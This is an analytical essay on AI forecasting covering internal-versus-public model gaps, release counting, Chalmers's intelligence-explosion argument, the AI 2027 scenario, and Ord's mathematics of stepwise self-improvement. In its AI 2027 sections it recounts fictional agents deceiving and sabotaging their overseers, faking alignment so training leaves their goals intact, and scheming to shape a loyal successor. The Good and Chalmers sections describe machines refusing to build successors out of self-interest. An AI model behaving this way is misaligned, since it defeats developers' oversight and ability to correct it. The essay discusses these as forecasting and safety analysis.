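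The day before, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years. The assumptions concerned how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

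A forecaster tracking AI's mathematical ability would want to count these results in early October, but a chart of released models had no dot for either system then. The chart would show the advance later, if the developer released the model or a successor with similar abilities.

Limited releases raise a different problem. On 28 October 2026, when Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its composite index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The rule that Kwa and colleagues use would put the model on a chart from the day Google announced it, while a chart of what the public can use would leave it out until access widened. Either choice is reasonable, but a trend line that mixes them will show jumps that come from release policy.

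Some outsiders do test internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable ones for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR publishes a model's time horizon only once that model is public, so its chart can lag behind what its staff know.

### How many months ahead?

The best public figures come from Anthropic. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on an investigation by METR, lists three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which was public.

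Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from the same investigation to compare internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. The comparison includes each internal model only from the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the figure leaves out any earlier period when only a few researchers had access.

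Dividing points by the index's monthly rise converts them into months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 in February 2025, and Model 4 scored 178.6 in late September 2026, an average rise of about 2 points a month. METR found that growth had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which implies a recent pace of around 2.4 points a month. At that pace, five points would be about two months. The calculation assumes both scores come from the same version of the index, so it can't distinguish two months from two and a half.

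Another of the three, Model 3, gives a rough check. METR (2026) observed an early version on 23 September and already considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The public learned this nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November, by which time the model had been named Claude Mythos 5.2. GPT-4.5's gap was longer, at about five months, but it included post-training as well as any use by staff.

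Comparable figures for OpenAI are missing, but a remark by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding agent Codex, suggests that early access mattered. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him calling GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months. That figure reflects a seller's judgment of how much work the model saved, and the model itself may have been less than six months ahead.

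At the long-run pace of METR's chart, the horizon would grow by only about 22 percent during a two-month gap. If capability doubled every month, it would grow fourfold in that time. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes this point and also expects the gap to lengthen. Before a public release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its partners and deal with lawyers. It also trains the model in skills its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this takes staff away from building the next model.

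Safety fears could also lengthen the gap between building a model and releasing it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some staff at both companies think their newest systems may be too dangerous to release. If a company never released its best model, the public trend could flatten while internal progress continued. But competition gives companies a strong reason to release, and the gap has been a few months at most in the evidence from 2026 so far.

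### Four releases in seven weeks

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in the seven weeks up to 18 November. Counting releases can make progress look faster than it is. If Google's capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 32 percent in seven weeks, whether Google released one model or four. Counting only whole version numbers can hide progress, since Argon, Carbon and Neon are all Gemini 4.

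More frequent releases help a trend line by shortening the periods with no data, but they help less than their number suggests. Models that one developer releases a few weeks apart probably share much of their training, so four of them are far from four independent observations.

Frequent releases can also bias a line drawn only through record-setting models. Every test score contains some random error, and the highest score is more likely than most to have benefited from luck. If four equally capable models have independent errors of the same typical size, the best score will exceed their true level by about one standard deviation on average. With twelve models, the excess is about 1.6 standard deviations. A chart of records can therefore rise a little faster just because developers release more models. The effect on METR's line is probably modest, since most of its error is shared between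 models and cancels out.

Record charts also leave out other kinds of progress. Neon came third on Artificial Analysis's index, so it set no record, but as a coding agent it performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at around half the cost per task. That could matter more to a company running thousands of agents than a few extra points on the index. METR's chart also has gaps because testing a model takes at least one or two weeks and METR's staff is small. In mid-2026, its page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

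### Questions that depend on a name

Forecasting questions often depend on a release too, and sometimes on a particular name. In 2023 and 2024, many people tried to predict whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. It didn't, but anyone who used that question to judge whether AI would make a large advance in 2024 would have reached the wrong conclusion, because o1-preview came out that year and was a large advance.

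The same question asked about 2025 would have resolved yes. But someone who cared about training compute, and took "GPT-5" to mean a model with a hundred times as much as GPT-4, would have been wrong about the compute even if they had predicted the release correctly. Such questions are still useful to people who care about the product itself, such as a business planning its purchases.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, without tying the forecast to a named model. The median guess was 24 hours. This forecast is about capability, but checking it still depends on METR's ability to measure the answer. METR now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the question may never resolve cleanly.

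### How well the lines have predicted

Despite these weaknesses, trend lines built on release dates have a fairly good record. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend only to models from 2023 to 2025 and left out the shortest tasks, it agreed with the trend since 2019. During those years, developers moved to reasoning models and version numbers stopped tracking compute, but neither change moved the horizon far from the trend. After GPT-5's launch, when many people thought progress was stalling, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

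We can test a trend line against the table of horizons by starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every 207 days. This gives just under 4 hours for November 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached about 5, a difference well within the measurement error. For February 2026 it gives about 5 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12. A forecaster who switched to Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time in August 2025 would have predicted about 8 hours, which is much closer.

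Cotra's forecast was also too low. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra had raised the estimate to 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the real figure would be over 100. The error arose because the growth rate had increased, not because of anything to do with model generations, and the increase was visible in public releases within a few months.

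A good record on test scores also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some difference was expected because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's, but this one is very large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

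For a forecast of 2030, a two-month gap between internal and public models is small compared with these other errors. It matters more to someone who needs to know whether progress is speeding up now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, but it appeared thirteen months later, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

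## What do named successors do to scenarios of AI training AI?

Scenario writers have to describe models that don't exist yet, whereas a trend line needs only existing ones. They often do this by naming each model and having it build the next. Good (1959) had already suggested, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people could use a good enough machine for "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow.

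### Good's machines and Chalmers's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) developed this into an argument for an intelligence explosion. Good expected machines far cleverer than any person to design all later machines.

Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this would not stop progress, because such a machine could add new equipment to itself and "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". So the best-known early account of machines designing their successors also includes the alternative of a single machine that keeps changing.

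Later writers picked up the successors. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's passage about machines designing better machines, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned it into a formal argument. Chalmers, a philosopher, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

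1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. The timing is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

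For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether people build AI by a method they can easily improve. Brain emulation may not be one, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it cleverer. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

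Chalmers introduces generations with the third premise. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If each AIₙ leads to an AIₙ₊₁, the sequence never ends, and enough steps add up to AI++.

These scenarios depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. If every gain is 10 percent instead, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

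A single system that kept retraining itself could pass through the same sequence, because *n* counts amounts of improvement, not machines. AI₅ would be the system's state after five steps' worth of gains. Chalmers writes that the path requires only "a certain sort of self-improving system". The steps could also be much smaller. At 1 percent each, a hundredfold increase takes 463 of them. His argument needs improvement that repeats without dying away, and numbered generations are a convenient way to write the induction. They don't give dates. His claim that AI++ would come "soon after" AI+ relies on a further assumption, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

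Separate successors do matter to one of his defeaters, which is that AI+ systems might decline to create successors, perhaps because they realise that doing so is not in their interests. That choice is starker when the successor is a different system with different goals than when one system changes a little every day and each version closely resembles the last. Naming successors could therefore affect scenarios about AI systems' goals more than scenarios about their capabilities.

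### Agent-1 to Agent-5

The most widely read recent story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which speeds up work on the next. By early 2027 they have fully automated coding, and by the end of the year they far exceed people at every cognitive task. China steals one of the models, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that another is working against the company. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company switches to a safer way of building AI.

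AI 2027 acknowledges that developers keep changing a model after its initial training. It says OpenBrain "finishes training" Agent-1 in late 2025 but calls the phrase "a bit of a misnomer", because the company keeps updating the model and partly retraining it. A footnote gives examples, such as extra training data for obscure programming languages and a curriculum for using Slack. In another footnote, AI 2027 expects OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months but leaves out the incremental releases for brevity.

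By January 2027, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Kokotajlo, who described weekly and then daily fine-tuning in reply to Patel, called this a clumsy solution that better methods would replace around mid-2027. In June, OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs and relies on almost continuous reinforcement learning. Agent-4 "begins life as a copy of Agent-3" and differs from it through more and better post-training, so a real company might well release it as Agent-3.5.

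The story also includes a measure that doesn't depend on model names. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" compares how fast OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress with how fast its people would make it without AI. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Time in the scenario | OpenBrain's best agent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
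| Just before Agent-2 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier grows most, about sixfold in five months, while the model is still called Agent-3. It rises by only a third in the change from Agent-2 to Agent-3, and it doubles when Agent-4 arrives. Someone who remembers the plot as a series of new agents would put the acceleration in the wrong places, although the correct figures are in the text.

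### What the names do to the plot

Named models make decisions easier to dramatize. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders debate in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a more advanced model, as if they were choosing between two objects. But if OpenBrain keeps updating its models, the value of stealing one rises gradually, so the leaders are weighing a slightly better copy next month against the risk that OpenBrain's security improves first.

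OpenBrain's own decisions also tend to be tied to named models. It presents Agent-2 to the government, decides not to release it, and lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini for a week before the public gets it. Some of this is realistic, because real developers freeze a version before testing and releasing it. But the most important decision in the story is the committee's vote on slowing down. Rather than following a launch, it comes after evidence of sabotage has accumulated and a former employee has leaked a memo to the *New York Times*.

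The names narrow the options at that moment. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. A company that trains almost continuously would presumably have saved many versions between the two. It could search them for the point where the suspicious behaviour began and restart from just before it, much as OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody in the story considers this option, which might preserve more of OpenBrain's two-month lead over China but might also fail if the problem began long before anyone could see it.

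The named models in AI 2027 make a gradual change in goals look like a series of abrupt ones. The summary describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, Agent-3 as misaligned but not hostile, and Agent-4 as deliberately scheming against OpenBrain. In the longer account, training slowly distorts an identity that was originally helpful and honest. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so scheming does not begin on any single day.

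In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. But if training continues every day, Agent-4 first has to keep its own goals from changing. *AI 2027* partly addresses this by suggesting that a model may learn to behave however its trainers want while its real goals hardly change, and that further training then does little to alter them. The story portrays those goals confidently, but Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the writers gave the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

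In the scenario, spies copy Agent-2's weights in February 2027, when the multiplier is about 3. By August the Chinese company DeepCent has trained the copy further and reached a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. OpenBrain is at 25 by then. If DeepCent hadn't trained the copy, its multiplier would have stayed at 3 or lower, at most an eighth of OpenBrain's. The scenario treats stolen weights as a starting point that loses value unless the thief keeps training them. Readers are likely to shorten this to "China steals Agent-2", which leaves out the further training.

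### Milestones in place of agents

The forecasts published with the story don't depend on the agents. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses four milestones, each describing what an AI system can do.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast date, if the first milestone comes in March 2027 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | – | 5 |
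| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

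The range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, which no single sequence of agents can convey.

The writers estimate how long each stage would take people without AI help, then apply a speed multiplier that rises steadily during the stage. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take people about 3.5 years, but it takes about 4 months with a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25. If the multiplier stayed at 5 until the new researcher was ready, as it would if a fixed agent did all the work, the stage would last more than 8 months. So a reader who imagines each agent as a finished tool could double their estimate of the stage's length. A steadily rising multiplier can make the estimate too short, because it leaves no time for training runs.

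The date of the first milestone, the superhuman coder, comes from METR's trend in time horizons. The scenario starts with AI that completes 30-minute tasks at an 80 percent success rate, and the milestone requires tasks of slightly more than a working year, which is about 12 doublings. The first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the one before, so all 12 take about 23 months, from spring 2025 to spring 2027. If every doubling took four months, all 12 would take four years, and the superhuman coder would arrive in 2029. Naming the agents doesn't affect this two-year difference, which comes entirely from the assumption that doublings speed up.

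### What the writers revised, and what critics attacked

The writers' median forecasts were later than the title AI 2027 suggests. According to AXRP's interview with Lifland, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. The scenario gives the writers' medians for a superhuman coder as 2028 to 2030, although 2027 was still the most likely single year for some of them.

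Lifland said the team could easily adjust the compute figures, but moving events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting. So they made few such changes. Detailed scenarios have this drawback because a change in timing affects the whole plot, and renaming the agents would not have reduced it.

Larger revisions to the forecasts followed. In May 2025 Lifland changed the timelines model in response to feedback, which lengthened the estimates "noticeably but not greatly", according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. In December the team replaced its timelines and takeoff models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as full automation of coding ("Automated Coder") and superintelligence. It puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model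 did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that the new model's 33 parameters make it hard to understand and easy to fit too closely to past data. One parameter sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model has 8 parameters.

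The original forecast had a similar weakness. If every doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last, all future doublings together take less than 27 months. The time horizon would then become infinite by the middle of 2027, whatever its starting value. A possible defense is that the forecast uses the curve only as far as the superhuman coder and then switches to another method. But the curve still gives nearly the same date for a strong starting model and a very weak one, so that date depends little on the evidence.

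Another of the original arguments did go wrong by relying on release dates. It was that time horizons should grow faster because the gap between training and release seemed to be shrinking. GPT-4 was rumoured to have been released seven months after its pre-training ended, while xAI released Grok 3 after about a month. But a shrinking gap makes progress measured by release dates look faster than it is, so it counted against the conclusion. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

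A forecast with no named agents could have contained the same mistake. The disputes over parameters and curves could also have arisen without named agents, and they account for far more of the uncertainty about dates than the names do.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to correct misunderstandings about its changing forecasts. In July it released a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about it. In August the project added more methods for forecasting coding automation.

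### Why writers keep the names

Lifland gives practical reasons for writing a concrete scenario. People are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and the story makes the danger feel more real. Readers can also object to a particular event and say what they think would happen instead. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts, and Lifland credits this with much of the project's success. Naming the models also makes the story easier to follow, because "Agent-4 deceives its overseers" is simpler than the same claim about whatever weights OpenBrain was using that week.

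Names are less useful for checking a forecast. OpenBrain is fictional, so nobody can verify that Agent-1 arrived on time. But AI 2027 also makes predictions about its agents that people can verify, such as a score of 80 percent in early 2026 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. People can check this prediction because it gives a score and a date, and the agent's name just helps them find it in the story.

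Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is some evidence that this kind of detail can work. It came out in 2021 and described the following years one by one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* argues that someone who didn't know its date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. But that judgement comes from Alexander's own blog, and one success before AI did much AI research is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

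CFG, a European think tank, contrasts Kokotajlo's single story with the sets of scenarios used in other fields, which develop several futures side by side. The oil company Shell publishes such sets about energy, and climate researchers use pathways that combine written accounts of different societies with modelled economic data. Having several branches makes it harder to mistake one sequence of events for the forecast. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its writers worried that a single one would make them look too confident. But both endings share the same agents and dates up to the committee's vote, so the branching shows uncertainty about how people respond and almost none about the speed of progress.

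A scenario that tells a single story also needs some way to handle unlikely events. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. Choosing the most likely outcome every month would always leave the event out, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. He suspects the team included too few such events. Readers who judge the scenario by its individual surprises will therefore find it implausible, but a scenario without any surprises would be less realistic.

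The same team also runs a tabletop exercise that starts from a capability instead of a named agent. By 2025 it had run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants including congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI 2027 describes an opening set in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and can run its own version. Players can discuss what to do about the system without knowing its number, which removes the temptation to count agents. But they still start with one newly built system and a theft that has already happened, so the stolen copy looks as much like a finished object as it does in the story.

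## Does self-improvement in steps follow a different curve from smooth self-improvement?

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up research by a steadily rising multiple, while in the story one agent replaces another every few months. In August 2026 Ord modelled both kinds of progress mathematically and found that they can lead to different kinds of growth. Smooth progress takes capability past every finite level before a fixed date if each gain in capability speeds up research enough, which Ord calls singular growth. When progress comes in steps, the same gains produce singular growth only if the steps keep shortening fast enough.

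### Progress as a smooth curve

Let *A* be a measure of an AI system's capability and d*A*/d*t* the rate at which it rises. Many recent models of self-improvement assume that this rate is proportional to a power of *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when *r* is above 1, each takes less time. Every case in the table starts at *A* = 1 with *k* = 1, and *t* is in years.

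| *r* | *A* after *t* years | At 0.5 years | At 0.9 years | At 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| ½ | (1 + *t*/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | e^*t* | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

With *r* = 2, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one year, and *A* goes to infinity as the year ends. Any *r* above 1 produces a singularity like this at a finite time. If *A* starts at 1, that time is 1/((*r* − 1)*k*), so at *r* = 1.1 the singularity would be ten years away.

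This kind of equation comes from growth economics. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, progress rises with the number of researchers, but they duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, with λ at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate given by β. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model can't stay exponential. But once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The equation then takes the form above with *r* = 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular whenever λ exceeds β.

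Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as illustrative values, which gives *r* = 1.39. Their λ is high by Jones's standard, since it implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the progress. In this version *A* measures efficiency, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers rises sharply without any of them having to become cleverer.

If the rate of progress is proportional to *A* log *A* rather than a power of *A*, growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. In smooth models, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow, and raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to produce a singularity.

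### The same gains, one turn at a time

The smooth equation leaves out the time it takes to turn an improvement into a working system. Ord therefore writes *A*ₙ for capability after *n* turns of the loop and adds the gains turn by turn:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ).

If *f*(*A*) = *A*², the counterpart of *r* = 2, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five turns. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any finite number of turns, because each turn adds a finite amount.

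Plotting the sequence over time requires a length for each turn *n*, which Ord calls the generation time, *T*ₙ. If every turn takes a year, capability is only 2 on the date when the smooth version becomes infinite. If each turn instead takes a month and adds *A*²/12, which keeps the initial pace the same, capability reaches 6.9 after a year. It is nearly 6 million after eighteen months, but it never becomes infinite.

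If the generation time is fixed, or has a minimum above zero, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds. With a minimum of one month, for example, at most twelve generations fit into a year and 120 into a decade, and each adds a finite amount.

### What a singularity requires

Singular growth becomes possible again if the turns keep getting shorter. By Ord's theorem, capability passes every finite level before a fixed date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

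- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total (the Zeno condition).
- Given enough turns, *A*ₙ exceeds any level (the boundlessness condition).

The name Zeno refers to an ancient puzzle about a runner who must cover half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on. The runner still arrives because the times for these stages, each shorter than the last, add up to a finite total.

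If the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many generations take place before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many generations can't exceed it. For example, gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1.

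Generation times can shrink toward zero without producing a singularity. Suppose successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four and the eight after those. The pattern continues, so the total time grows without limit.

Ord illustrates how sharp this boundary is with two imaginary loops. In one, turn *n* takes 1/*n* of a year, say, and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the other, turn *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Only the loop with tiny gains has a singularity, but this may matter little in practice. Starting from *A* = 1, the loop with huge gains passes 10^600 after 25 months. The loop with tiny gains needs about 63 years to reach 100, and its singularity comes after just over a century.

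### Solomonoff's example

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking generation times, which Ord retells. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind these doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computing speed passes every finite level within four years.

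The example meets both conditions, but only by assuming that chips can be produced absurdly fast. After ten turns, computers are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half remains. In the eleventh turn, a new generation of chips would have to be designed, manufactured and installed in about 17 hours. The example also leaves out the ever more researchers and capital that chip progress has needed.

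The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require an exponential speed-up. If generation *n* of the machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2, ½, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If generation *n* is only *n* times as fast, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

### Steps that shorten on their own

The October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, which cites Ord's earlier analysis, is the closest thing to a published reply to him. In their main model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and a more capable system finds the next one sooner. If each improvement doubles capability, then with their illustrative values each wait is on average about 24 percent shorter than the one before. Waits that shrink by a constant proportion add up to a finite total. Li and colleagues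 prove that this stepwise process becomes singular exactly when the matching smooth equation does, even if the improvements vary randomly in size.

So steps alone do not prevent a singularity. This is consistent with Ord's theorem, because the model assumes that the waits shrink towards zero. But the wait between improvements differs from the time one improvement takes to go round the loop. If a laboratory had a hundred three-month experiments running, it could get a new result almost every day, but each result would still take months to produce a better AI researcher. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay of this kind, the singularity disappears.

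*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also pairs an equation for each update cycle with a continuous one, and uses the stepwise equation to set upper and lower bounds on the continuous one. But Ord's theorem shows that a singularity in continuous time has a stepwise counterpart only if the cycles get shorter fast enough.

### What a floor on generation time does

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. Suppose, for example, that capability doubles with each generation. The first generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, until they reach a minimum of one month.

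Without the floor, the generation times would add up to 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, and capability would become infinite after ten years. With the floor, the generation times stop shrinking after 24 generations, or about 110 months. From then on capability doubles every month, so growth is very fast but only exponential.

| Turns completed | Capability (start = 1) | Months with the floor | Months without it |
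|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 78 |
| 24 | 17 million | 110 | 110 |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 119 | 116 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 136 | 119.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 186 | Just under 120 |

Once the self-improvement loop can't get any shorter, the curve depends on how much each turn of the loop improves capability. If each turn added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth would settle into a straight line. Ord finds a fixed proportion more plausible and sketches an intelligence explosion in four phases. Growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into a faster exponential when the loop reaches its minimum length, and levels off as capability nears some upper limit.

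Companies can also choose to set a minimum length for each step, as Anthropic does by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. As long as the company kept that rule, growth through any loop that depends on new models could be very fast but not singular.

### Why doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually report doubling times, since they can measure them without knowing anything about the loop. The doubling time during turn *n* is

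*D*ₙ = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ/*A*ₙ₋₁).

Doubling time depends on both the length of a turn and the gain from it, so very different loops can have the same doubling times. In the table below, loop X is Solomonoff's. Each turn of loop Y takes two years, but the gain per turn grows enormously.

| Turn | Loop X | Loop Y | Doubling time in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years, ×2 | 2 years, ×2 | 2 years |
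| 2 | 1 year, ×2 | 2 years, ×4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 6 months, ×2 | 2 years, ×16 | 6 months |
| 4 | 3 months, ×2 | 2 years, ×256 | 3 months |

After four years, loop X has passed every finite level, while loop Y has completed two turns and multiplied capability by 8. Loop Y's doubling time also falls towards zero, but it stays at each new value for twice as many doublings as before. The first doubling takes two years, the next two take a year each, and the next four take six months each. Every turn therefore takes two years, and the total time grows without limit. Even so, after ten years loop Y's capability is about 2 billion times the starting value.

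The original *AI 2027* timelines forecast reached its infinite time horizon by extrapolating shrinking doubling times, with no assumption about how long it takes to train a better model and put it to work on research. Anyone who infers a singularity from shrinking doubling times is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that this process will also get shorter.

Doubling time is also ambiguous when progress comes in jumps. Li and colleagues begin with a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. In their smooth model, progress accelerates right away, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If progress instead comes in tenfold jumps with the same initial average pace, the first doubling takes about 15 months on average, because nothing changes until the first jump.

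### Which loop sets the pace

A developer has several generation times, because its feedback loops take anywhere from seconds to decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* groups the loops into software, chip technology and chip production. It forecasts that AI will automate the software loop first and the production loop last. Delays are also shortest in software, which requires training new models, and longest in chip production, which requires building new factories.

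All these loops can run at once. Suppose a pre-training loop takes six months and doubles capability each time, while a scaffold loop takes an hour but can add at most 50 percent to what a given pre-trained model can do. In five years, pre-training multiplies capability by 1,024, and the scaffold raises that to at most 1,536. Even if the scaffold loop runs thousands of times, the pre-training loop determines the long-run growth rate. In terms of the theorem, the scaffold loop's gains have a limit, and the pre-training loop, which can keep adding gains, can't become arbitrarily short.

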